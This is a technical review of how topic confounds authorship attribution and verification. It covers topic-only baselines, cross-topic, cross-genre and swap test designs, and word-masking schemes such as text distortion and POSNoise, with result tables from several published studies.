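Sawatphol and colleagues turned their datasets into a benchmark called RAVEN with a "topic shortcut test", which subtracts a model's score on HITS fandoms from its score on random ones. A large difference is meant to indicate reliance on topic. In their illustration, a model that falls from 0.80 to 0.56 is a worse choice than one that falls from 0.75 to 0.72. However, their own results suggest that a small drop does not rule out reliance on topic. TopicFit, which uses almost nothing but content, lost 0.022 of its overall score, and O2D2 lost 0.023, a difference too noisy to mean much.

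### Names as a topic cue

Character names are a likely source of TopicFit's success, since most are too rare for its mask to remove. Brad and colleagues found that a neural model also used them. They trained BERT to judge whether two fan-fiction texts had the same author, then applied Integrated Gradients, a method that estimates how much each word contributed to a decision by adding up the changes in the output as the input moves from a blank text to the real one. When the test authors and fandoms had also appeared in training, names such as "serena" and "russell" contributed most. In a model trained and tested on different fandoms, names contributed less. The evidence is a few example passages, which cannot show how common the pattern is.

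In a second, stronger experiment, Brad and colleagues replaced every name in a smaller training and test set with its type, so that "Wolverine" became "person". BERT's overall score on unseen authors and fandoms rose from 81.7 to 83.1 out of 100. On DarkReddit, a set of 1,026 examples from a Reddit forum about the darknet, with different subjects and much shorter texts, training without names raised the overall score from 67.0 to 72.6 and the AUC from 83.0 to 86.4. If names had been a dependable sign of the author, removing them should have lowered the scores. The gain was not uniform. A character-based version of BERT improved overall on the fan fiction (71.0 to 73.6), but its AUC fell from 89.0 to 84.4.

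Someone checking a new collection could add an easy baseline that uses only the names in each text. It can also reveal cues that are neither topic nor style, such as email signatures.

### Rewriting the style instead

A topic-only baseline keeps the topic and discards the style before testing. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) instead trained attribution models on people's original texts, then tested them on new texts by the same people, rewritten for clarity and professionalism by a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. Their main aim was to find out how AI writing assistants affect an author's identifiability, but this kind of rewriting changes style much more than subject matter, so any remaining accuracy depends largely on content.

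The experiment used three collections, all older than generative AI: personal blogs (50 authors), emails from the energy company Enron (20 authors), and Reuters C50, news articles (25 authors) in which each journalist covers a fixed beat. LUAR assigned each text to the author whose average training vector was closest to the text's own vector. A surface model used the frequencies of words and short letter sequences. The table gives the percentage of texts that each model attributed correctly.

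| Collection | Guessing | LUAR, original | LUAR, rewritten | Surface model, original | Surface model, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blogs | 2 | 81.5 | 15.0 | 81.0 | 42.5 |
| Enron email | 5 | 71.3 | 18.8 | 93.8 | 65.0 |
| Reuters C50 | 4 | 71.0 | 70.0 | 91.0 | 81.0 |

Heavy rewriting lowered LUAR's accuracy by 66.5 percentage points on blogs but by only 1 point on Reuters, or one article out of 100. A journalist's article about the car industry is still about the car industry after an assistant rewrites it. A classifier that used only function words lost much of its accuracy on Reuters, so the rewriting did remove stylistic cues there.

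The topic explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topic. News prose is already close to the professional style the assistant was aiming for, so rewriting may have changed it less than it changed blog posts. Topic keywords or beat labels for the Reuters articles would have tested the explanation directly. The score on the rewritten blog posts may also reflect some style that survived the rewriting.

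Malik and Awan also tested how much two encoders depend on word order by shuffling the words in each text. LUAR's accuracy fell from 71.0% to 20.5%, while that of MiniLM, a general-purpose encoder they used as a topic-sensitive baseline, fell only from 38.5% to 36.0%. Shuffling preserves every word, including function words, so MiniLM's small drop suggests that it relies on content but doesn't establish it. Sign-off names and quoted text in their email collection were a further cue, and removing them lowered LUAR's accuracy on unshuffled emails from 71% to 58%.

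### Naming the authors of 34 papers

Frontier language models need a different kind of baseline, because they identify authors from what they learned in pretraining rather than from a set of candidates. Desai and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 34 natural-language-processing papers that appeared after its training cutoff and that an AI-text detector classified as human-written. They gave the model either five topic keywords or the title and abstract, and asked it to name one early-career and one senior researcher who work on the problem. When they gave it the full text, they asked instead for the most likely junior and senior author. An answer counted as correct if either person was among the paper's authors.

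| Input | Question | Papers with an author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this? | 12% (4 of 34) |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% (18 of 34) |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% (26 of 34) |

The low score from keywords shows that knowing a paper's general field is rarely enough to identify its author. It is not safe to assume that the rise to 53% comes from more detailed topic knowledge or that the rise to 76% comes from style.

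A title and abstract contain much more than a topic. Titles often name a method or dataset in one group's series. An abstract may combine two narrow problems that only one laboratory works on together, or present a result as the next step after earlier work. Such details are far more specific to an author than a topic like "machine translation" or "evaluation". The abstract also carries some of its authors' style. Desai and colleagues told the model that they were not asking who wrote the paper, but that does not prevent the model from using these cues.

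The full text adds clues besides style. Desai and colleagues removed author names, acknowledgements, the bibliography and web links before testing, but they left citations within the text, and researchers tend to cite themselves. The question also changed between the second and third rows, so some of the difference may come from the wording. Asking "Who wrote this?" for all three inputs would have made the comparison cleaner. With 34 papers, each one accounts for about three percentage points.

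Their test on peer reviews separates topic from authorship better, because someone other than the reviewer wrote the topic-only input. Given the title and abstract of the paper under review, Opus 5.5 named the reviewer of 2.0% of 789 public reviews. Given the review itself, it named 28.4%. The abstract's style cannot help identify the reviewer, so the 2.0% baseline is close to pure subject knowledge. The 26-point gap is not all style, because a review also contains its writer's criticisms, recommendations and sometimes citations of their own work. Across the full set of 1,559 public reviews, Opus 5.5 identified the reviewer in 76.2% of those that cited the reviewer's own work and 10.7% of the others.

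When Google's Gemini 4 Argon paraphrased the texts to hide their authors' style, Opus 5.5's accuracy at identifying the authors fell from 41.2% to 15.6% on private peer reviews. On papers, whose content points more directly to their authors, it fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%.

### Why a high score is not proof

A topic-only baseline measures how well topic alone can identify authors on a given test, not whether a particular model relies on topic. In fan fiction, for example, content words may be enough to match authors even when a full-text model relies mostly on punctuation. LUAR illustrates the difference, since rewriting the texts removed most of its accuracy on blogs but almost none on Reuters. One encoder can encode both style and topic, and which of them matters depends partly on the candidates it has to tell apart.

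Content words can also reflect style. TopicFit keeps every verb, adverb and misspelling that is too rare for the mask, and a writer whose characters always "smirk" rather than "smile" will do so in any fandom. Some of the AUC of 0.950 may therefore come from wording habits that would carry over to new subjects. Reducing a text to keywords or topic proportions removes most of these habits, so a high score from those inputs is stronger evidence that topic itself reveals the author.

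A low score from a baseline that counts words doesn't prove that topic reveals little about the author, because a neural encoder can exploit similarities that the baseline misses. For example, the baseline treats "car" and "automobile" as unrelated, while the encoder places them close together.

Another useful check is whether a model gives higher same-author scores to pairs of texts with more similar topics. According to Sawatphol and colleagues, the PAN organisers did this using non-negative matrix factorisation, another kind of topic model. A correlation across all pairs is ambiguous, because even a perfect verifier would show one if same-author pairs were closer in topic. The correlation among different-author pairs alone is more informative. If scores still rise with topical similarity among these pairs, the model is probably treating a shared subject as evidence of a shared author,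 although people who write about the same subject may also write in similar ways.

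## Designing tests in which topic does not give away the author

Besides running a topic-only baseline on an existing test, researchers can build a new test from texts chosen so that topic doesn't help, or so that it points to the wrong person. Suppose author A has written only about films and author B only about cooking, and a model trained on their texts has learned to match topics and nothing else. Its accuracy depends on the design of the test:

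| Design | Training texts | Test texts | Accuracy of the topic-matching model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | A on films, B on cooking | More by A on films, more by B on cooking | 100% |
| Held-out topic | A on films, B on cooking | A and B on travel | 50% (guessing) |
| New genre | A's film reviews, B's recipes | A's and B's emails | Depends on what the emails are about |
| Swap | A on films, B on cooking | A on cooking, B on films | 0% |

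### Random splits

A random split sets aside some of each author's texts for testing, so the training and test texts have the same mix of topics and genres. Failing such a test is strong evidence against a model, because it could not identify the authors even with topic to help. A high score is weak evidence that the model recognises style, because using topic as well tends to raise the score (Bischoff, Deckers and colleagues, 2020, *The Importance of Suppressing Domain Style in Authorship Analysis*).

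Some current benchmarks don't control for topic either. Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) built *AuthBench* from 428,150 texts by 153,825 people in ten languages and 66 genres, which they sorted by language, genre and length but not by topic. For each text, a model has to find others by the same author among 21,808 candidates. They tested 47 neural models and three simpler methods without training any of them on the benchmark. The best, a general-purpose embedding model called multilingual-e5-large, placed a correct match among its first five results in 25.8% of searches (a Success@5 of 0.258). A method that counts short letter sequences did so in 19.7%. Finding an author in a large, mixed pool is still hard for general-purpose models, even when the test doesn't control for topic.

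The best score for each genre in AuthBench ranged from 83.8% on research papers to 8.8% on media reviews. Huang and colleagues suggest that authors' personal habits are more regular in some genres. Topic is at least as plausible an explanation, since a physicist may write about one problem for years while a reviewer moves on to another film. The letter-sequence method, which picks up technical terms, scored 61.3% on research papers and 3.5% on media reviews. These scores can't show which explanation is right, because genre in AuthBench is also correlated with language and length.

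The best verification result, an AUC of 0.968, could come largely from telling languages apart. The different-author pairs include every non-matching pair in the pool, and given AuthBench's mix of languages, two random texts share a language about 13% of the time. A model that recognised only the language would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.93, assuming that each author writes in one language.

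### Held-out topics

A cross-topic test uses texts on topics that the training texts don't cover, while the authors and usually the genre stay the same. If a model does worse on it than on a random split, some of what the model relied on was tied to the training topics.

A low score on texts with mismatched topics is much less informative without a score for the same methods on matching topics. Wang cites a 2019 study in which the best of 12 verification methods scored 0.533, close to chance, on Reddit texts with mismatched topics. With no matching-topic score, we can't tell whether the change of topic caused the failure or the texts were just difficult.

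In *Consistent yet Contextual*, Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared splitting users' comments by subreddit, or topical forum, with splitting them at random. They selected 2,669 Reddit users who had each written at least five comments in at least ten subreddits. They assigned 60% of each user's subreddits to training, 20% to tuning and 20% to testing. As a control, they split the same users' comments at random, with the same number of comments per user in each part. Their model represents each author as a mixture of several clusters of vectors, on the theory that people have more than one way of writing. The vectors come from SADIRI, an encoder whose developers chose its training texts to discourage reliance on topic.

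The model placed the right author among its top eight candidates for 75.1% of comments on the random split and 68.4% on the held-out subreddits. This modest drop is more reassuring because Yadav and colleagues chose the held-out subreddits separately for each user, so a subreddit held out for one person could be a training subreddit for another. A model that relied heavily on topic would tend to name that other person, and so do worse than by guessing.

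There are two reasons for caution. Different subreddits can cover the same subject, as two forums about rival football clubs do, and this is a form of the topic leakage described above. The selection also excluded people who post in only a few subreddits, for whom a topic shortcut would work best. In a separate analysis, Yadav and colleagues found these people the easiest to identify.

The result of a held-out-topic test also depends on how many topics the training texts cover. Wang describes a 2014 study by Sapkota and colleagues that compared training on one topic with training on several, using four documents per author in both cases. Training on several topics gave higher accuracy on a new topic in all 24 comparisons. Two held-out-topic scores are therefore hard to compare unless the training sets covered a similar number of topics.

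### The same author in another genre

A stricter test also changes the genre, for example from essays to emails. The author stays the same, but formality, sentence length and usually the topic change. A model may fail because it relied on topic, or because people write differently in emails. Separating these explanations requires a crossed collection, in which every author writes about every topic in every genre.

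Goldstein-Stewart, Winder and Sabin (2009), in *Person Identification from Text and Speech Genre Samples*, built a test in which topic does not give away the author. They had 21 students discuss the same six topics, such as the Iraq war and the legalisation of marijuana, in emails, essays, blogs, online chats, interviews and group discussions, and transcribed the speech. They trained a support vector machine classifier on the frequencies of common words and word categories. It identified the student 94% of the time on average when they held out one topic at a time, and 82% of the time when they held out one genre at a time. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

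Changing the genre lowered accuracy more than changing the topic did, although the genres included speech. Accuracy was lowest, at 67%, on chats and group discussions. In another experiment with a shorter word list, classifiers trained on a single written genre averaged 36% accuracy on other written genres and 6% on speech.

The study also shows that a feature can have little effect in one test and greatly reduce accuracy in another. Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues added five topic words ("catholic", "church", "marijuana", "marriage" and "school") to that shorter list. On held-out genres, average accuracy barely changed, from 75% to 76%, because each student's text in a genre covered all six topics. On held-out topics it fell from 87% to 65%, and when the held-out topic was marijuana it fell from 95% to 29%.

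These results are old and come from a small group of undergraduates, who wrote about 22,000 words each, far more text per writer than most investigators have. The results have still shaped the field's view of topic, because later researchers reused the texts. Wang warns that three of the most cited studies of topic analyse this one corpus, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

Researchers now often use the HIATUS Resource Sets (HRS), which the US intelligence research agency IARPA created for a programme on identifying authors and protecting their privacy. The first set contains 855 English texts by recruited participants and about 37,000 texts from websites (IARPA, 2024). It covers five genres: board game reviews, instructions, citizen journalism, and forum posts about literature and about science. According to Wang's survey, every recruited author wrote in all five, but IARPA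 reports that they chose their genres and wrote between one and eight texts in each. In later rounds, the organisers assigned the genres, added shorter English texts and texts in Russian and Chinese, and recorded participants' typing to catch text pasted from AI tools (IARPA, 2025).

In the cross-genre version of the test, a system receives an author's texts from one genre and has to find the same author's texts from other genres among the website texts. In an example from Agarwal, Barry and colleagues (2025), *Cross-Genre Authorship Attribution via LLM-Based Retrieve-and-Rerank*, the query is a participant's instructions for making a curtain tie-back, and the text to find is the same person's news article about earthquakes in Turkey and Syria. The pool also contains somebody else's instructions for making a rug and a third person's article about media coverage of the war in Ukraine. A system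 that matches topics or genres would wrongly choose the rug instructions.

Two general search methods, one that matches content words and one that matches meaning, did poorly on HRS. They act as topic-only baselines, so their poor results suggest that topic is of little help in identifying the author in this test. Agarwal and colleagues fine-tuned one large language model to search the pool and another to re-order the best results. Their system beat the previous best Success@8 by 22.3 percentage points on the long English texts and 34.4 points on the medium-length ones, so earlier systems had missed a good deal of author-specific information.

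HRS can't separate the effect of genre from that of topic, as the student corpus can, because each genre comes with its own subjects. Models may also have seen one of the genres in training. *Separating Style from Substance* (2024) treats the citizen journalism texts as the same genre as RealNews, a collection of news articles used to train authorship models.

A text's source is another possible shortcut, unrelated to topic. The target texts were all written by recruited participants, while most other candidates come from websites. IARPA warns that spacing may reveal whether a text began as a Word file or a web page, and recommends making it uniform. A system that could tell the two sources apart could narrow tens of thousands of candidates to several hundred without recognising anyone's style.

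### Swapping authors and topics

The strictest design for detecting a topic shortcut uses the same authors and topics in training and testing but swaps which author writes about which topic. Bischoff and colleagues did this with pairs of fan-fiction authors who had both written in the same two fandoms, using 200 passages of 500 words from each author. A model might train on author A's Harry Potter stories and author B's Star Wars stories. One test kept this pairing with new stories, and the other used A's Star Wars stories and B's Harry Potter stories. The difference between the two scores estimates how much the model depends on the fandom.

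They repeated the experiment with 600 passages in the usual pairing and ten in the reverse pairing for each author. The table gives average accuracy in percent; guessing would score 50%. All the models except the neural encoder counted character trigrams (sequences of three characters).

| Model | Usual pairing | Swapped | Usual pairing, ten reversed examples | Swapped, ten reversed examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
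| Naive Bayes | 100 | 44.6 | 100 | 51.5 |
| Random forest | 97.4 | 50.6 | 97.3 | 49.9 |
| SVM | 98.9 | 67.4 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| SVM, rarer words masked | 97.4 | 89.2 | 98.1 | 94.5 |
| Adversarial encoder | – | – | 90.8 | 86.9 |

Anyone choosing a model by its score on the usual pairing would have picked Naive Bayes, which was perfect there but worse than guessing after the swap. The plain SVM fell by 31.5 points but stayed well above chance, so it had learned some style as well as topic. Replacing the rarer words with asterisks before counting trigrams lowered the SVM's score by only 1.5 points on the usual pairing and raised it by almost 22 on the swapped one.

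The ten reversed examples roughly halved the plain SVM's loss, from 31.5 to 15.4 points, but barely reduced the loss for Naive Bayes and did not reduce it for the random forest. The SVM probably improved more than Naive Bayes because it gives extra weight to examples that are hard to classify, whereas Naive Bayes averages over all of an author's passages, and ten passages in 610 hardly change an average. Masking alone cut the loss to 8.2 points, and masking combined with the reversed examples cut it to 3.6.

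Bischoff and colleagues trained a neural network, the adversarial encoder, to help one classifier identify the author while making it harder for a second classifier to identify the fandom. The encoder needs some reversed examples, because if author and fandom always coincide, removing all information about the fandom also removes information about the author. Its accuracy dropped only 3.9 points between the two tests, but it was still less accurate than the masked SVM on the swapped test. A small drop is not enough to recommend a model, since one that guessed on both tests would show no drop.

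A held-out-topic test would not have revealed any of this. When Bischoff and colleagues trained on equal amounts of both authors' writing in two fandoms and tested on a third, even Naive Bayes scored 91.7%. Because the training texts were balanced, the classifier could not use fandom to predict the author. The result therefore doesn't show how the same method would perform when trained on a collection where topic and author are correlated, as they are in most collections.

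### Separating topic errors from style errors

With only two authors, every wrong answer in a swap names the person whose training texts were on the topic of the test text. A model that was confused by topic and one that was simply bad at style would make the same mistakes. Altakrori, Cheung and Fung (2021), in *The Topic Confusion Task*, solved this by using at least four authors in two groups. The groups train on different topics and exchange them for the test. In the smallest version, suppose the test text is by A and about society:

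| Author | Training topic | Test topic | If the model names this author |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Politics | Society | Correct |
| B | Politics | Society | Same-group error |
| C | Society | Politics | Cross-group error |
| D | Society | Politics | Cross-group error |

Topic matching can't explain why a model confuses A with B, because B's training texts were also about politics. The confusion suggests that the model failed to tell the two styles apart. A model that matches topics would name C or D instead. Some of these cross-group errors happen by chance, so they point to topic matching only if there are more of them than chance would produce.

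Altakrori and colleagues used 508 *Guardian* articles by 13 writers on four topics, with 12 writers in each run and about ten training articles per writer. If topic had no influence, about 55% of a model's errors would be cross-group, because six of the eleven wrong answers are in the other group. The table gives percentages of all test articles, and the last column gives accuracy on an ordinary held-out-topic test.

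| Features | Correct | Same-group error | Cross-group error | Held-out topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric measures | 63.1 | 15.7 | 21.2 | 61.2 |
| Part-of-speech sequences | 72.0 | 11.5 | 16.6 | 71.0 |
| Character sequences | 70.1 | 6.8 | 23.2 | 77.3 |
| Word sequences | 62.5 | 7.9 | 29.6 | 77.7 |
| Word sequences, rarer words masked | 76.8 | 7.9 | 15.3 | 77.9 |
| Masked word sequences, stylometric measures and part-of-speech sequences | 83.3 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 82.8 |
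| BERT, one model per author | 51.6 | 8.2 | 40.2 | 67.3 |

Stylometric measures, such as punctuation counts and function-word frequencies, got fewer articles right than character sequences did. However, 57% of their errors were cross-group, close to the 55% expected by chance, so their main weakness is that they capture style incompletely. The share of cross-group errors was 77% for character sequences and 79% for word sequences. Part-of-speech sequences, which record patterns such as "article, adjective, noun" without the words themselves, were fairly accurate, and 59% of their errors were cross-group.

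Plain and masked word sequences scored almost the same on the ordinary held-out-topic test, at 77.7% and 77.9%. But when the topics were swapped between groups of authors, the masked version scored 14 points higher, almost entirely because it assigned fewer texts to authors in the wrong group.

BERT did badly, and 83% of its errors were cross-group. Altakrori and colleagues suggest that pretrained models give words like "color" and "colour" similar vectors, which hides a useful clue to the writer. This 2021 result used very little training text per author, so it doesn't show how current encoders trained on thousands of authors would do. The topics were also newspaper sections, and an article on politics may have much in common with one on UK news. If so, the swap changes less than the labels imply.

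A test that swaps two writers' topics deliberately exaggerates the problem. Few real cases involve two suspects who have exchanged topics, so the score on the swapped test does not predict accuracy in practice. A large drop in score also does not prove that a model has learned nothing about style, since topic may have outweighed it.

Suitable authors are also scarce. From 5.8 million fan-fiction stories, Bischoff and colleagues could have drawn about 1.26 billion two-author problems with the usual pairing, but only 93,238 with a swap. For verification, researchers can get some of the same effect by choosing different-author pairs from a single conversation, or by pairing texts as in the hardest sets of the STEB benchmark.

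## Masking topic words before training

In the swap experiment above, hiding the rarer words helped a simple classifier more than adding ten reversed examples per author did. Masking replaces the words most likely to reveal the topic before the text reaches the model, so the model stays the same. It usually helps models that count words or letters when authors change topic, but it has made some neural encoders worse. It is still partly unclear which words to hide and whether the model causes these losses.

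### One sentence under each scheme

Take the sentence "David angrily chased the thieves to London, but they had a car." The main schemes turn it into the following, where X stands for a masked word:

| Scheme | Result |
|---|---|
| Text distortion, one asterisk per word | `* * * the * to *, but they had a *.` |
| Text distortion, one asterisk per letter | `***** ******* ****** the ******* to ******, but they had a ***.` |
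| Text distortion, first and last letters kept | `D***d a*****y c****d the t*****s to L****n, but they had a c*r.` |
| Proper nouns masked | `X angrily chased the thieves to X, but they had a car.` |
| POSNoise | `§ © Ø the # to §, but they had a #.` |
| Random mask, one pass | `David angrily X the thieves to London, but they had a car.` |
| Random mask, another pass | `X angrily chased the thieves to London, but they had a X.` |

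Efstathios Stamatatos introduced text distortion in 2017. It keeps the k most frequent words of English, hides the rest, and replaces digits with a hash sign, so it needs only a word list. Stamatatos later added versions that keep parts of the hidden words. *Syllabic Quantity Patterns as Rhythmic Features for Latin Authorship Attribution* (2021) explains that the version that keeps first and last letters draws on psychological studies in which the outer letters of a word mattered more to readers than the inner ones.

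The choice of k, the number of words left unmasked, is a compromise between preserving style and hiding topic. Halvani and Graner (2020), in *POSNoise*, chose 170, the value at which the style-related words on the list outnumber the topic-related ones by the widest margin. With k at 1,000, words such as "system", "data" and "information" stay unmasked.

Halvani and Graner also objected that an asterisk hides the difference between a noun and a verb. Their scheme, POSNoise, uses a part-of-speech tagger to replace each content word with a symbol for its word class, such as # for a noun, § for a proper noun, Ø for a verb and © for an adverb. It leaves unchanged a fixed list of function words, contractions, phrases such as "of course", and verbs with little meaning of their own, which is why "had" survives. The list also includes "therefore", which text distortion masks when k is 170. POSNoise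 depends on the tagger, which may make mistakes on slang and doesn't exist for many languages.

*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* introduced the random mask as a method that would work in 36 languages. The method treats the most frequent tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training texts as function words and masks the others at a rate of 20%, choosing again each time a text is used in training. If each of the six content words in the example is one token, a pass hides 1.2 of them on average, and about a quarter of passes (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26) hide none. The encoder therefore still receives most of an author's vocabulary, including any favourite words, but cannot rely on a particular word being there. Test texts are not masked.

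### Gains for models that count words and characters

Counts of character sequences depend partly on topic, and masking can separate grammatical uses from topical ones. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric*, give the example of the four-character sequence "f th", which occurs in "of the" but also in "grief therapy". Masking "grief" and "therapy" leaves only the grammatical uses.

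The early results fit this account. Nini and colleagues report that Stamatatos's text distortion improved results when the texts differed in topic or genre.

Sundararajan and Woodard (2018), in *What constitutes "style" in authorship attribution?*, looked for the words responsible for the correlation between author and topic. They built a model of each author's character sequences and assigned each test text to the author whose model could encode it in the fewest bits. They then hid one word class at a time in *Guardian* texts by 13 writers and in posts by 674 IMDb users. They also tested hiding only the common nouns that a topic model identified as typical of an author's subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

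| Hidden words | *Guardian*, new topic | *Guardian*, new genre | IMDb, no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.4 | 69.8 | 64.8 |
| All proper nouns | 80.3 | 82.5 | 58.4 |
| All common nouns | 69.1 | 71.4 | 50.5 |
| Topic-related common nouns | 73.1 | 73.0 | 62.3 |
| All verbs | 67.3 | 74.6 | 63.0 |
| All adjectives | 69.5 | 69.8 | 63.3 |
| All adverbs | 67.9 | 73.0 | 63.9 |

Hiding proper nouns added ten points on new topics and almost 13 on a new genre. Hiding every common noun made little difference to either, presumably because losing some stylistic choices cancelled the benefit of removing topic. The new-genre scores are rough. They are all consistent with a test set of 63 book reviews, which would make the gain from hiding names only eight reviews.

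The small gain from hiding only topic-related nouns deserves some scepticism too, because Sundararajan and Woodard tried several settings of the topic model and reported the best one. Still, the topic model left alone plainly stylistic words such as "perhaps", "indeed", "surely" and "nothing", which a part-of-speech mask may hide along with the topic words.

On IMDb, where users could keep writing about the same subjects, every mask lowered accuracy, and hiding the common nouns lowered it by 14 points. The model had learned, in part, what these users write about, and that helped in this test.

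Masking can also remove too much. When Sundararajan and Woodard removed all the words and kept only the grammatical structure of each sentence, accuracy on new topics was 24.1%, compared with about 8% for guessing among 13 writers.

Halvani and Graner compared POSNoise with text distortion, using six verification methods on seven English collections. With k at 170, POSNoise was more accurate in 34 of the 42 combinations of method and collection. Text distortion did better as k increased, but Halvani and Graner suspected that this was due to the extra topic words. According to Nini and colleagues, POSNoise clearly improved verification over unmasked text when the texts came from different domains, but often made it worse when they came from the same domain.

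Nini and colleagues made POSNoise a fixed part of their own verifier, LambdaG. It turns the known author's writing into masked sentences and estimates how probable each token is, given up to nine tokens before it. It does the same for 100 random samples of sentences by other people. Each token in the questioned text then contributes

λ = average over the 100 samples of log( P(token | context; author) / P(token | context; sample) )

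and the verifier adds up the contributions. Suppose the author puts a comma after "but" 20% of the time, and the samples all do so 5% of the time. Each such comma then adds log(0.20/0.05) ≈ 1.4 in favour of the author. An examiner can look up which tokens produced the score, which is an advantage in court.

LambdaG did better overall than seven other methods on twelve collections. This is good evidence that a verifier built on masked text can work well, but it doesn't measure the effect of masking, because LambdaG cannot run on unmasked text. Four of the other methods also received masked text, a fifth uses only topic-neutral features, and the remaining two were neural networks pretrained on ordinary text.

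### Losses for neural encoders

Masking has a poorer record with encoders. In 2021 Zhu and Jurgens trained encoders on Amazon reviews with the content words hidden. They measured performance with F1, which balances the share of "same author" answers that are correct against the share of same-author pairs found. According to Wang, the better encoder reached 0.786 on a test with 64,248 reviewers. The remaining words therefore still help to identify authors, but measuring how much performance masking loses would also require a score on unmasked text. *Separating Style from Substance* reports a loss from masking.

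*Leveraging Multilingual Training for Authorship Representation* has the most direct comparison. The researchers trained a pretrained RoBERTa model on English texts four times, changing only the mask. The "stopword" mask keeps only the words on a standard list of function words, and the "part-of-speech" mask hides proper nouns. The table gives Recall@8 in percent for kinds of text that did and did not appear in training.

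| Mask in training | Familiar domains | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.60 | 14.64 |
| Stopword | 10.34 | 7.88 |
| Part-of-speech | 19.14 | 12.97 |
| Random, 20% | 24.66 | 16.24 |

On familiar domains, only the random mask helped. The stopword mask cut Recall@8 by more than half, and even hiding proper nouns, which had helped so much on the *Guardian* texts, lowered it by more than three points.

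It is unclear whether the random mask helped by suppressing topic. If it did, the gain should be proportionally larger on new domains, where knowledge of the training topics is less useful. RoBERTa gained about the same on familiar domains (9%) as on new ones (11%), but a small Llama model gained 3% and 9%, which fits the topic explanation better. Random masking also produces many slightly different copies of each training text, which may improve an encoder whichever words are masked. The researchers chose the 20% rate based on results on familiar domains, where topic is most likely to help, so the best rate for authors who change subject could be higher.

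Masking content words does not always lower an encoder's scores. When Wang and colleagues masked words by part of speech during training, the encoder's ability to rank authors changed very little, which they took as a sign that it had not depended much on the masked words.

Current practice follows the poorer results from masking. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) uses POSNoise with all the non-neural verifiers but not with the neural ones, to avoid disrupting the vectors they learned in pretraining.

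### Is the model or the mask responsible?

The losses may come from the kind of model used. A pretrained encoder has learned from ordinary sentences, and a string such as "the # to §" is unlike anything in its pretraining, whereas a model based on symbol counts has no pretraining to conflict with the masked text. The mask may also remove too much. Hiding every content word removes the author's choice between "thieves" and "crooks" along with the topic of theft, and losing that choice would hurt any model.

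The published results cannot separate these explanations, because the experiments differ in other ways too. The gains come mostly from tests in which each author's texts differed in topic or genre. In the encoder tests, an author's two texts could share a subject, even in a domain that was new to the encoder. The loss on IMDb shows that a counting model also does worse when masking removes a useful topic cue. In the direct comparison with RoBERTa, the researchers also masked only the training texts, not the test texts. They suspect that this mismatch caused the losses from the fixed masks, but did not test this.

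Brad and colleagues improved BERT's overall scores by replacing names with their types, so it seems premature to rule out masking for neural models.

To separate the explanations, an experiment would train a counting model and a pretrained encoder on the same texts under five conditions: no mask, names hidden, all content words hidden, and two controls, one for each mask, that hide the same number of randomly chosen words. That makes ten models, not counting repeats to measure the effect of chance. The experiment would test each model on the same authors writing about familiar topics and about new ones, with the test texts both masked and unmasked. The Reddit users studied by Yadav and colleagues would be suitable because each had posted in at least ten forums.

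| Cause of the encoder's losses | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Pretrained encoders need ordinary text | On new topics, the same mask helps the counting model and hurts the encoder. Hiding random words hurts the encoder about as much. |
| The mask removes style | On new topics, hiding all content words hurts both models, and more than hiding random words does. |
| Training and test texts don't match | The encoder recovers when the mask also covers the test texts. |
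| Topic was a useful cue | Both models lose on familiar topics and gain on new ones. |

More than one of these explanations could be true. I can't safely interpret the evidence without the experiment, but the IMDb and BERT results make it unlikely that the kind of model is the full explanation.

### Topic survives in the function words

All these schemes leave function words in place, on the assumption that their use doesn't depend on topic. Mikros and Argiri tested this assumption in *Investigating topic influence in authorship attribution* (2007), using the Greek newspaper articles described earlier. Each of the two authors contributed 50 articles on culture and 50 on politics. Mikros and Argiri used analysis of variance to test whether the average of each of 68 style measures differed between authors, between topics, or between topics in a way that depended on the author.

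The four common function words that varied with topic were the words for "to", "will", "don't" and "that". All four also varied with author, so hiding them would remove evidence about the author too. Of the other six, only the word for "and" varied with author, and five with neither. Mikros and Argiri suggest that topic affects function words indirectly, through the structure of phrases and the way a text links its ideas. For instance, a column on politics may use "will" more often because it discusses what a government will do.

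Mikros and Argiri also found that average word length and the shares of seven- and eight-letter words varied with topic. Text distortion with one asterisk per letter preserves this information. The frequencies of 12 of the 32 letters also depended on topic, in some cases differently for the two authors. Many of these letters are common at the beginning of Greek words, so they suspect that the technical terms of a subject are the cause. If so, a mask that keeps first letters preserves some information about the topic.

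A single asterisk per word avoids both problems. It also preserves the ratio of content words to function words, which distinguished the two Greek authors but not the two topics. The study is small and the affected words may be different in English, but a classifier could tell culture from politics using measures that contained no content words, so hiding every content word cannot guarantee a text without topic.

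### Choosing a mask and checking it

Proper nouns are the safest words to hide when authors are likely to change subject. They reveal a lot about topic and little about style, and hiding them gave the largest gains on the *Guardian* texts. Hiding common nouns tied to an author's usual subjects has a smaller and less certain benefit. Verbs, adjectives and adverbs are better left alone if only the topic changes, since hiding any of these classes lowered the *Guardian* model's score by one to three points. Function words, contractions and punctuation are also better kept. For a pretrained encoder, the random mask has worked best, and if names are hidden instead, they are best hidden in the test texts as well. If the authors will keep to their subjects and topic is fair evidence, even hiding names may lower performance, as it did on IMDb.

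These rules come from a few collections, so it is worth checking them on the texts at hand:

1. Collect texts by people who have each written about the same two or more topics, in equal numbers if possible. Keep one part for choosing the mask and another for the final score.
2. For each mask, train one simple classifier to name the author of a masked text and another to name its topic. A good mask brings the topic classifier close to guessing and leaves the author classifier nearly as accurate as before. Halvani and Graner used topic classifiers in a similar way to examine text distortion at different values of k.
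3. Train the intended model with the most promising masks and test it on topics that are new for each author, as well as on a random split. A random split alone will usually favour the lightest mask, because topic still helps there.
4. Repeat the training with an equal number of randomly chosen words hidden.

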